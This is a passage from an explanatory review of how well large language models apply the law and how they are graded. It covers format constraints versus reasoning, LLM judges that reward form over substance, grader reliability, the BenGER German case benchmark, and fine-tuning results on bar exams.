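Format compliance and substantive accuracy can each improve without the other. A mask that blocks invalid tokens can make the format perfect without improving the reasoning. Reasoning training can produce better answers from a model that does not follow instructions about commas.

Strict formats and reasoning compete mainly when a model has to work out the answer and satisfy the format in the same limited stretch of text. Researchers have removed most of the loss in reasoning while keeping a strict format, by putting the reasoning field first, simplifying the form or allowing a longer answer. The evidence therefore doesn't support a fixed trade-off between the two.

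The most reliable remedy is therefore to separate reasoning from formatting. Lee and colleagues let models answer freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second step. Compared with the one-step method, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points overall. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing both in one pass, applying the mask only after the model outputs a signal that it has finished reasoning.

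In the test closest to writing a legal essay, Lee and colleagues had an LLM judge score responses to 500 writing tasks. Writing directly in LaTeX lowered the quality of Qwen3-32B's texts by 6.8 points, and the loss remained when the judge saw only the prose. When the model wrote the text first and formatted it afterwards, the loss was 0.5 points. Switching on the model's reasoning mode did not help, perhaps because it still had to write the prose and the markup together.

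## Graders who reward form

A grader may give a well-organised essay extra marks for reasoning even when its reasoning is no better. An experiment that compares prompts would then count a tidier layout as better legal analysis. The marking of a Polish legal exam shows how poorly a grader's scores can reflect the substance of an answer.

### Three judgments on a public contract

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. Applicants for membership must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. Their exam has 50 single-choice questions, followed by two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three models: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. The models took it after the human candidates but under the same time limits,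 and the researchers submitted each model's first output uncorrected.

Each judgment came from several prompts. The models first used zero-shot prompts to extract details such as the date of the appeal and the fee paid. Ordinary code turned these details into the passage on formal requirements, so part of each judgment's form came from a program. The models then listed each allegation with the facts and provisions behind it, searched earlier rulings for similar problems, and decided whether to uphold the allegation.

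The deciding issue in the case was an incomplete document in a company's bid. According to the solution key, the public authority should have asked the company to complete it under Article 107(2) of the procurement law instead of rejecting the bid.

The official committee marked the three judgments, and the researchers also had GPT-4o grade them as an LLM judge. Its prompt included the solution key, eight criteria, and an instruction to grade as critically as a senior judge would. One criterion was whether the judgment applied the law accurately to the facts. In the table, C is the committee's mark and J is the LLM judge's.

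| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: C | GPT-4.1: J | Claude: C | Claude: J | Bielik: C | Bielik: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic, or wording of the ruling (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
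| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The results label the fourth criterion "logic," but the judge's prompt defined it as a clear and enforceable ruling.

A pass requires 50 points and no cardinal errors, which are mistakes serious enough on their own to fail a candidate. The committee found such errors in all three judgments. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal and confused the rule on completing documents with the question of whether the bid met the specification. Claude reached a largely correct result but cited articles that do not exist and contradicted itself. GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant rulings and, in the committee's words, "invented a problem not present in the case".

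The LLM judge's prompt left out the rule about cardinal errors, but the rule might not have helped. The judge identified that Bielik had used Article 107(3) where it should have considered Article 107(2), the central point of the case, but called this a "minor discrepancy" and gave 28 of the 30 marks. It described Claude's provisions as correctly referenced. It also described Bielik's text as wordy in places, although the committee had found it too short to understand.

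A preference for good form can't explain all of this, because the judge also overlooked bad form, giving Bielik 15 marks for construction where the committee gave 1. Its three totals spanned only 5 points, while the committee's spanned 29, which suggests general leniency or a superficial reading. Either would make the judge useless for comparing prompts, because a grader that gives similar totals to answers the committee scored 8 and 37 will not detect an improvement in reasoning.

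The committee's marks are open to question too. Its members knew that models had written the judgments, and zero for legal provisions seems severe for a text with a largely correct result. They said the work was so unlike a human candidate's that knowing its origin made no difference. Blind marking could have tested this, but the researchers had to drop their plan for it because they could not disclose the exam questions in time. Having GPT-4o mark some human judgments, both passes and fails, would also have helped show whether it was lenient towards everyone.

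The committee's own experience is the clearest evidence that form can mislead. Karp and colleagues report that its members at first shared the impression that the judgments were legally valid and found the faults only on closer reading.

### Models trained to sound like ChatGPT

Researchers had seen a similar effect in 2023, when many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion weights this way, on up to 150 million tokens of text. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

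The imitation had clearly worked for style. The last column of the table compares two sets of ChatGPT answers to the same prompts, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Feature of the answers | Before training | After training | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

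Factual accuracy did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. One imitation answer about a machine-learning method followed the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but was wrong throughout. The crowd workers were not experts and could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's grades showed much the same preferences, so using a model as the grader did not solve the problem.

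The same study found that narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, the larger model scored 27. This resembles the finding that examples in a prompt help more when they closely match the question, although only training changes the model's weights.

Later work also trained models to imitate the reasoning behind the answers. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), training on a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning can transfer much of its ability, and works far better than training on final answers alone. *Imprinting* (2026) also lists several successful methods, but repeats the warning that a model can copy another's outputs without acquiring its abilities. The 2023 result therefore holds for one way of training and does not show that imitation can transfer only style.

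### Disagreement between human graders

Legal experts are harder to fool than crowd workers, but they often disagree, as Nagl's review of the evidence shows. In 1968, Klein and Hart had 17 US law professors grade the same essays without a marking guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In a more recent German study by Hufeld, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from a mock exam. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass.

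Some of this disagreement is random and shrinks when several people grade each essay. If their errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders. With r at 0.58, the formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for two graders, 0.81 for three, and 0.96 for 17. The last figure matches what Klein and Hart found for their professors' average.

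Averaging does not remove a bias that all the graders share. Nagl cites studies in which law exam grades rose with answer length and legal jargon, and other research found that legible handwriting raises grades. Length and jargon can be signs of merit, since a longer essay may cover more issues and a good lawyer uses the right terms. But sample essays in a prompt may well change both, and Claude 3 Opus could have earned some of its extra marks on the Japanese essays by sounding more like a lawyer.

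### Length in lawyers' choices

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the length of an answer affects practising lawyers' evaluations of it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, with prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. Fifty-one lawyers then evaluated the answers, either by scoring each one with a detailed rubric or by choosing the better of two.

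When the lawyers compared two answers directly, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scoring put the higher-level answer first in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half, and took more than twice as long. The researchers then combined the lawyers' judgments on each task into a ranking and compared it with the intended order. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.91 for the direct choices and 0.15 for the rubrics.

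This evidence against rubrics is weaker than it seems because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers generated new versions of the lower-level answers to reverse which answer in a pair was longer, and collected 300 more choices. They estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for higher-level answers, beyond the 50% expected from chance, was associated with length. Applying that estimate to the overall figure would leave a rate of about 56%, hardly better than the rubrics.

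The estimate assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues also point out that careful legal work may need more words, so the association isn't necessarily a bias. The intended order came only from the instructions to Claude, so a lawyer who disagreed with it may have been right about the particular answers.

The rubrics may have covered the wrong things. On individual criteria, both answers earned the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons. If a rubric awards a point for mentioning a clause, for example, a brief mention scores as well as a careful analysis.

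### Grading with and without a scheme

Despite this result, Nagl concludes that task-specific criteria do the most to align LLM judges with human graders. Such criteria also seem to help people. In a German study by Strecker and colleagues, the spread of grades was 2.94 points among graders with a grading scheme and 5.25 among graders without one.

A general criterion such as "applies the law accurately" leaves the grader to work out the correct application. For the burglary case, a specific criterion could be "finds that 20:40 is before the start of night at 21:00". The tidy answer plainly fails this criterion despite its headings, while the rough notes pass.

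Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, tested the effect of a scheme on 27 models. The models graded 71 student answers to a take-home case in criminal law and 16 answers to a mock exam in public law. Each prompt included a grading scheme, a sample solution, both or neither. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between the model's grade and the human grade for the same script. E is the same average when the two sets of grades are paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives about 0. Because the differences are squared, a four-point error counts sixteen times as much as a one-point error.

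| Model and subject | Neither | Scheme | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, criminal | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5, public | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, criminal | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, public | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
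| GPT-5.1, public | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The scheme helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than the sample solution did, and both together helped most. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that models need to be told how legal quality converts into points. In public law, GPT-5 with both aids agreed with the instructor as closely as human assistants using the scheme did. But there were only 16 scripts, so a few different grades could change the level of agreement a good deal.

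GPT-5.1 is the exception. In both subjects, it did best without either aid and worst with both. The reason is unclear, but the result means a scheme that helps one model as a judge may not help its successor.

GPT-4o, which gave the failed Polish judgments 85 to 90 points, was a weak grader of German scripts even with a marking scheme and a sample solution. A stronger grader might therefore have come much closer to the Polish committee's marks.

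High agreement can still leave large errors in individual grades. With its best prompt in public law, GPT-5 gave a grade at least two points too high 27% of the time. In criminal law, 58% of its grades were at least two points too high or too low. The criminal cases were longer and more open-ended, and a legal expert who had not set the exam wrote their grading scheme afterwards.

### Judges that agree with people

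Other studies also report LLM judges that agree well with human graders. Nagl describes a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four US law school exams. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. On yes-or-no criteria for legal research, three LLM judges agreed with the majority of three attorneys slightly better than the attorneys agreed with each other, though agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one person. The judge for *BenGER*'s German cases also came close to its human graders.

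*PLawBench* (2026), a set of practical tasks in Chinese law, tested candidate models as graders before choosing one. Three legal experts graded each sampled answer, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them most closely. For case analysis, the benchmark scores the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes separately, so readers can see whether a higher total comes from better reasoning.

These results rule out the general claim that LLM judges cannot grade legal writing, but they don't show that the judges ignore form. If human graders give longer essays higher marks, a judge with the same preference will agree with them more. A correlation can also be perfect even if the judge grades every essay three points too high, which would not affect the ranking but could turn a fail into a pass.

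Ordinary student scripts are also a poor test of this weakness. Good students tend to both write and reason well, so a grader that looked mainly at the writing could rank many scripts correctly. Models can write fluently while reasoning badly, as they did in the Polish judgments, and sample essays in a prompt may widen the gap between their writing and their reasoning.

### Testing form and application separately

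An experiment on sample essays therefore needs separate marks for form and application. The optional comments on the Japanese essays couldn't provide these, so every grader should complete the same checklist for every essay. The checklist would have one item for each element of the legal rule, and others for features of form such as the order of the parts and citation style.

Graders also must not know which prompt produced an essay. Removing the label is not enough if all the essays written with examples have the same headings. An editor can solve this by giving every essay the same layout, without adding or removing any statement of law or fact. Comparing marks for the edited and original versions then shows how much the layout influenced the graders:

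apparent gain in application = real gain + effect of layout

Suppose essays written with examples get 6 more marks for application than essays written without them. An editor reformats the essays written without examples to match the layout of the others, and different graders give the edited versions 4 more marks for application than the originals got. Layout then explains 4 of the 6 marks, and at most 2 come from better reasoning. The same method can test the effect of length if the editor cuts repetition from the longer essays or adds it to the shorter ones.

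Each essay needs several graders working independently because, as Nagl notes, people move towards a grade they have already seen. Using three graders would reveal whether one of them favours a particular layout, which the Japanese study could not do with single graders. Their disagreement would also show how large a difference between prompts must be to be credible.

The experimenter should also plant essays of known quality. For the burglary case, a tidy essay and a set of rough notes would both acquit for the right reason, and a second tidy essay and set of notes would both convict on the ground that it was dark. A sound grader gives the two correct answers the same mark for application and the two wrong ones the same lower mark. If the tidy wrong answer gets a higher mark for application than the correct notes, the grader's other application marks are unreliable too.

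Nagl proposes further checks of this kind for LLM judges. Padding an answer or adding an invented authority must not raise its mark, paraphrasing it must not change the mark, and removing the decisive reason must lower it. The experimenter decides the permitted changes in advance, so nobody can explain away a failure afterwards. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on defensible alternative solutions or on errors that follow from an earlier mistake.

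The experimenter also needs to check an LLM judge against blind human marks, on different exam questions from those in the experiment. They should measure the average difference in marks as well as the correlation, and repeat the check whenever the judge model changes. This is a lot of work, but it could save more. If three professors marked all 189 Japanese essays, they would have to do 567 markings, and a judge that had passed these checks could do most of them.

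## German case solutions and what improves the application of law

If every model receives the same instructions about format, the remaining differences in their marks should come mostly from substance. Nagl and colleagues made this comparison with *BenGER* by giving twelve systems the same German prompt. It described the appraisal style step by step, prescribed an outline running from "A." down to "aa)", and asked for continuous prose. It contained no sample solutions, only three example citations, such as "§ 823 Abs. 1 BGB".

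The systems solved 581 exam cases that a German journal for law students had published with expert solutions. The LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each answer with the expert solution and marked it out of 100. The pass mark was 50.

### Similar form, very different law

The judge used ten criteria.

| Criterion | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 20 | Reaching the expert's main results, or defensible alternatives |
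| Legal knowledge | 15 | Correct definitions and relevant provisions |
| Subsumption | 15 | Applying the definitions to the facts, with arguments |
| Issue-spotting | 10 | Finding all the main problems in the case |
| Legal bases | 10 | Choosing the right claims or offences and examining them in a logical order |
| Emphasis | 10 | Treating hard points in depth and easy ones briefly |
| Method | 10 | Visibly going from hypothesis to definition, subsumption and result |
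| Organisation | 5 | Clear headings and levels |
| Terminology | 3 | Precise legal language |
| Formal correctness | 2 | Correct citations and careful handling of the facts |

The judge's instructions forbid awarding marks for buzzwords without a definition or subsumption. They also forbid punishing the same mistake twice, so a solution that goes wrong early can still earn marks for sound reasoning afterwards.

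Nagl and colleagues report each system's average with and without the last three criteria, which cover form, so the marks for form in the next table can be calculated. The other seven criteria are rescaled to 100.

| System | Pass rate | Form, out of 10 | Other criteria, out of 100 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 8.4 | 59.3 | 1,558 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 8.4 | 57.8 | 2,649 |
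| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.7% | 8.4 | 55.9 | 1,710 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 8.2 | 48.1 | 2,796 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.1% | 8.1 | 46.2 | 1,570 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.6% | 8.1 | 46.7 | 2,498 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.1% | 8.0 | 42.1 | 1,906 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26.3% | 7.9 | 40.8 | 699 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 25.6% | 7.9 | 40.3 | 1,297 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13.4% | 7.8 | 35.6 | 1,122 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2% | 7.6 | 31.5 | 971 |
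| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% | 7.6 | 31.7 | 709 |

The best system scored about 11% higher than the worst on form, and 88% higher on everything else. Even the systems that failed almost every case got about three-quarters of the marks for form. A written description of the format, without any sample solutions, was evidently enough to get answers that looked right.

Pass rates exaggerate the gap in legal ability, because many answers scored close to 50. Average total marks ranged from 36 to 62. Length does not explain the ranking, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote nearly twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro and passed far less often.

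The marks for form are less certain than the rest because the judge agreed with human graders least on terminology and formal correctness. The judge may give nearly every answer the same marks for form, which would explain some of the similarity between systems. The method criterion, one of the other seven, also partly measures form. Nagl and colleagues do not report each system's average for subsumption or issue-spotting alone.

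They do report which combinations of faults the judge found in the 6,959 solutions.

| Fault | Solutions |
|---|---|
| More than 2,000 words, but at most half marks for subsumption and for emphasis | 992 |
| Good method, but low marks for legal bases and legal knowledge | 541 |
| Right result, weak subsumption | 18 |
| Wrong result, sound subsumption | 16 |
| Short answer, or no real subsumption | 10 |

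Hardly any solution left out the subsumption. The common fault was a long discussion with little depth, which the judge found in 20% of the flagship systems' solutions. Under Nagl and colleagues' definition, a 700-word solution is too short to have this fault, so the count is weak evidence of whether the smaller systems' analysis was deeper. Open-weight models more often built a well-formed argument on the wrong provision, which they may have applied competently.

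The result and the subsumption were almost always either both correct or both wrong. This could be because models rarely reach the correct result by luck in a long case solution, or because the judge marked the reasoning more generously when it agreed with the result.

### Human solutions and human graders

Nagl and colleagues wrote 15 new cases to compare the systems with people. Thirty-three participants, mostly law students, graduates and trainee lawyers, wrote 220 solutions, with two hours for each. They could use statutes, databases and the internet for every case, and for a random selection of cases, they could also use any language model.

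People averaged 50.0 marks and passed 52% of the time without a language model, compared with 65.7 marks and 88% with one. The four closed flagship systems averaged 65.8 on the same cases by themselves, so the participants may have added little to what their models wrote. But nobody recorded which models they used, so participants could have reached these marks either by improving a weak model's draft or by copying a strong model's.

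The benefit of AI help is not due only to stronger participants choosing the cases that allowed it. Participants could skip cases, and the less experienced ones more often skipped those they had to solve unaided, which should have raised the unaided average. Among the 23 people who worked both with and without AI help, the gain from it was 13 marks. Human graders who did not know the solutions' origin marked 30 of them and found a gain of 14, although with so few solutions the 95% interval ran from −1 to 30.

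The same graders checked the judge on 45 solutions, 15 written by systems and 30 by people. Three graders marked each solution, and their highest and lowest marks differed by 24 on average. The judge's marks correlated with the graders' average at 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.64 for those written by systems. Overall, the judge was neither stricter nor more lenient than the graders.

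A harder test was whether the judge could replace a grader. For each grader, the researchers checked whether the judge's marks or the grader's own were closer to those of colleagues who had marked the same solutions. They gave the judge a small advantage because it costs less, and required it to match at least half of the graders. It matched three of the five on solutions written by people but none on solutions written by systems, which are the ones the whole ranking depends on. None of the five other judge models passed on the system-written solutions either. There were only 15 of these, and no grader had marked more than 11, so the failure could be partly bad luck.

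The ranking of the systems is still fairly reliable. When the other judges marked the 15 new cases, their rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 or more. The pass rates are much less reliable, ranging from 58% to 88% depending on the judge. Readers can reasonably conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at German cases than Llama 4, but not that it would pass 83% of real exams. The 581 published cases had also been online with their solutions, so some systems may have seen them in training.

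### More reasoning, or a better method

Nagl and colleagues gave the same prompts to two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. On the new cases, the reasoning version averaged 41.3 marks and the other 37.8, but marks varied so much from case to case that chance could explain the difference. On 531 short questions about legal principles, a much larger sample, reasoning raised the average from 63.3 to 67.3. This gain was real but small compared with the 28 marks that separated the model from the leading systems on the full cases. The reasoning version also cost roughly 30 times as much per case.

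The test covers one open model from 2025, whose two versions differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. It shows that a reasoning mode alone does not make a weak legal model strong, though a strong model might gain more from one.

Describing the legal method in detail may help more. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases on freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether a state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

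One prompt only set the task, another included a legal expert's description of the four steps, and a third had the model first work out the method from the Court's own guide. Three law students trained in this area compared the answers with the Court's reasoning in 22 cases and scored each step from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing.

| Prompt | Steps present | Average score per step | Correct predictions |
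|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's description | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Method from the guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The expert's description raised the average score by half a point, although the answers became shorter. Roughly a third of that gain came from steps the model would otherwise have skipped. The rest came from better treatment of steps it would have included anyway, so the description seems to have improved substance as well as completeness. The guide prompt led the model to reason for much longer than the expert's description did, but it scored lower.

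None of this made the predictions more accurate. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have matched two of the prompts and got one fewer case right than the third. Raina and colleagues found practically no correlation between the quality of an answer's reasoning and whether its prediction was correct, but noisy scores could hide a real connection. The students agreed on the order of the prompts, but their scores for individual answers agreed little more than they would by chance.

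GPT-5.4 used the facts accurately but unselectively. It cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, compared with the Court's 13, and never invented one. It found more than 80% of the paragraphs in the prompt that the Court relied on. However, it often failed to pick out the facts that decided the case. Japan's bar examiners made a similar complaint about candidates who copied facts without explaining their significance.

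A case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Turkey shows the weakness. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, whereas officially published books posed less of a problem. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. When given the expert's description, it also wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the interference unlawful, but moved on to the next step without deciding. A firm finding of unlawfulness would have settled the case. The Court found the interference lawful, partly because the two sides did not dispute this, a fact the model was not given.

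### Training on labelled cases

Fine-tuning can improve a model's legal judgements more than most prompts do. *LAWMA* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on 260 classification tasks from two databases of US court decisions. In one task, the model must decide whether a Supreme Court decision overruled any of the Court's own precedents. A decision that only distinguishes a precedent, by explaining why it does not cover the new case, does not count as overruling it.

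Their model with 8 billion weights got 87% right. The best commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 78%, and a Llama model of the same size without this training got 59%. Even a model with only 135 million weights reached 77%. For a single task, training on a few dozen to a few hundred labelled cases was usually enough to outperform the commercial models.

Some of the improvement over the untrained Llama model may be due to format, since training also shows a model how to give its answer. Format probably doesn't explain the trained model's nine-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which should have had little trouble naming an option. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not adjust the prompts to suit each model, so a better prompt might have narrowed the lead. When they trained a model only on appeals court tasks, its accuracy on Supreme Court tasks rose by 18.8 points, so it had learned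 more than the labels of particular tasks.

These models choose a category without having to justify it. Much of what they learn is how the people who built the databases separated the categories, as with overruling and distinguishing. This is useful to a researcher who needs thousands of labels, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning would help a model explain why the facts of a new case satisfy a rule.

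### Training in the exam's own format

On Japan's multiple-choice bar exam, the layout of the training questions mattered more than their number. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* tested GPT-4.1 on the 2024 exam, where the pass mark was 93 out of 175. One version of the model trained on single statements labelled true or false, and another on complete questions from earlier exams. Some versions then reviewed their own answers, with an instruction to change an answer only if it was clearly wrong.

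| Version of GPT-4.1 | First answer | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no examples | 67.0 | Not reported |
| No training, five examples in the prompt | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Trained on 2,770 single statements | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Trained on 460 complete questions | 92.3 | 94.7 |

Including five examples in the prompt raised the score by about one mark. Training on a few hundred complete questions raised it by 25 marks, while training on six times as many single statements lowered it slightly.

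Small errors lose many marks in the exam's format. One question has three statements about the constitution, each to be marked 1 if correct or 2 if wrong, and the right answer is 211. One error reduces the score from 3 marks to 1, and two errors reduce it to 0. The version trained on single statements answered 1112, which has one digit too many, and scored 0.

The paper attributes the gain to a better ability to judge several legal statements together, but much of the gain may have come from format compliance. Random guessing on the question above would earn an average of 0.75 marks out of 3, or 25%. Without training, GPT-4.1 scored only 16% in constitutional law. If many of the constitutional law questions have this form, the model did worse than random guessing, and unusable answers are a likely reason. Constitutional law also accounts for almost half of the gain from training on complete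 questions.

The second step has not proved to be a general remedy. *XLaw-JP-27B*, an October 2026 paper by the same researcher, repeated the idea with a newer open model, which was shown the text of every article it had cited. The model changed 173 of its 1,232 answers, including 38 from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong. The paper also found that one system's score on a single exam paper varied by 10 to 16 marks between runs, so GPT-4.1's final score of 94.7 was a very narrow pass.

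The later paper also shows that the form of training answers can damage the substance of what a model writes. Training the model on 150 of its own correct answers, each with its full reasoning, raised its average by 3 to 8 marks, but training it on 15,000 short synthetic answers lowered its score from 105 to 70 in a single run. After training on the short answers, it wrote answers about an eighth as long and largely stopped working through the statements. Choosing sample answers for a prompt because they are short could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

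### Whether weak application persists

*BenGER* tested systems from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and developers have since replaced most of the leading ones. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the largest collection of open legal questions, mostly covers still older models. It contains 2,841 open questions from law exams at the University of Zurich, with the professors' own solutions. GPT-5 scored highest, with 70.2 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 67.4, but a preview of the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored only 55.4. GPT-4o scored 56.9 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.0.

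Three LLM judges marked these answers, and the lowest of their marks counted. On a sample of 50 answers, this combined judge was compared with three legal experts in turn, and each time its marks were closer to those of the other two experts, without any handicap. It thus passed the test that *BenGER*'s judge failed on solutions written by systems. This may be partly because taking the lowest mark protects against a single lenient judge. The marks don't show how many points each model lost through weak application of the law, but when Fan and colleagues read a selection of answers, they found flawed reasoning and incorrect or invented authorities.

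Their multiple-choice questions allow a rough estimate of how often a strong model misjudged a legal statement. Each of 385 questions had five statements, and the options were different combinations of true and false. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 68.6% of the time from 4 options, but only 35.6% of the time from 32. Five statements have exactly 32 combinations, so with all of them on offer the model had to judge every statement correctly and could not eliminate any option. If its errors were independent, it judged each statement correctly with probability p, where

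p⁵ = 0.356, so p ≈ 0.81

It was therefore wrong about roughly one statement in five. The version with 4 options hid most of these errors.

The open model in *XLaw-JP-27B*, which came out in the second half of 2026, did about equally well on a different test. It had to decide whether statements about Japan's Civil Code were correct. Even when the prompts included exactly the article that governed each statement, it was wrong about 19% of them. Since the model already had the right article, these were errors in reading or applying it. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and much larger ones may do better.

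Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model of late 2026, scored 173 and 171 out of 175 on two recent bar exam papers in the same study. When drafting contracts from a list of agreed terms, it carried out 97.8% of them. It did much worse at reviewing contracts, where it received one clause proposed by the other side and had to identify the risks for its client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. It covered only 47.5% of the points on checklists drawn from official commentary, and the best open models covered about half as many.

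One clause restricted how a company could use a trademark it had licensed. According to the commentary, the main danger was that anyone could ask for the trademark to be cancelled if the company misused it. Claude Opus 5.5 found this danger, but the smaller model missed it and wrote a fluent review about royalties, the length of the licence and quality control.

The 47.5% figure is not an error rate, because a review can be sound and still omit half of the main points in one commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 may also have raised good points that were not on the list. However, Claude Opus 5.5 prepared the checklists and marked the answers, including its own, which would tend to raise its score. The researcher works for the company that offers the smaller model, but that gives no obvious reason to understate a competitor's score.

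The models of early 2026 clearly still applied the law poorly, as did at least one small model released later that year. For the strongest current models, the only evidence is one contract test with an imperfect judge. It suggests that they still miss legal consequences an expert would notice, even when they make almost no mistakes on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. To test this directly, experts would need to mark these models' case solutions element by element. The Zurich collection would suit such a test. It would also suit a comparison of prompts with and without examples, because Fan and colleagues set aside 300 of its questions for use as examples.
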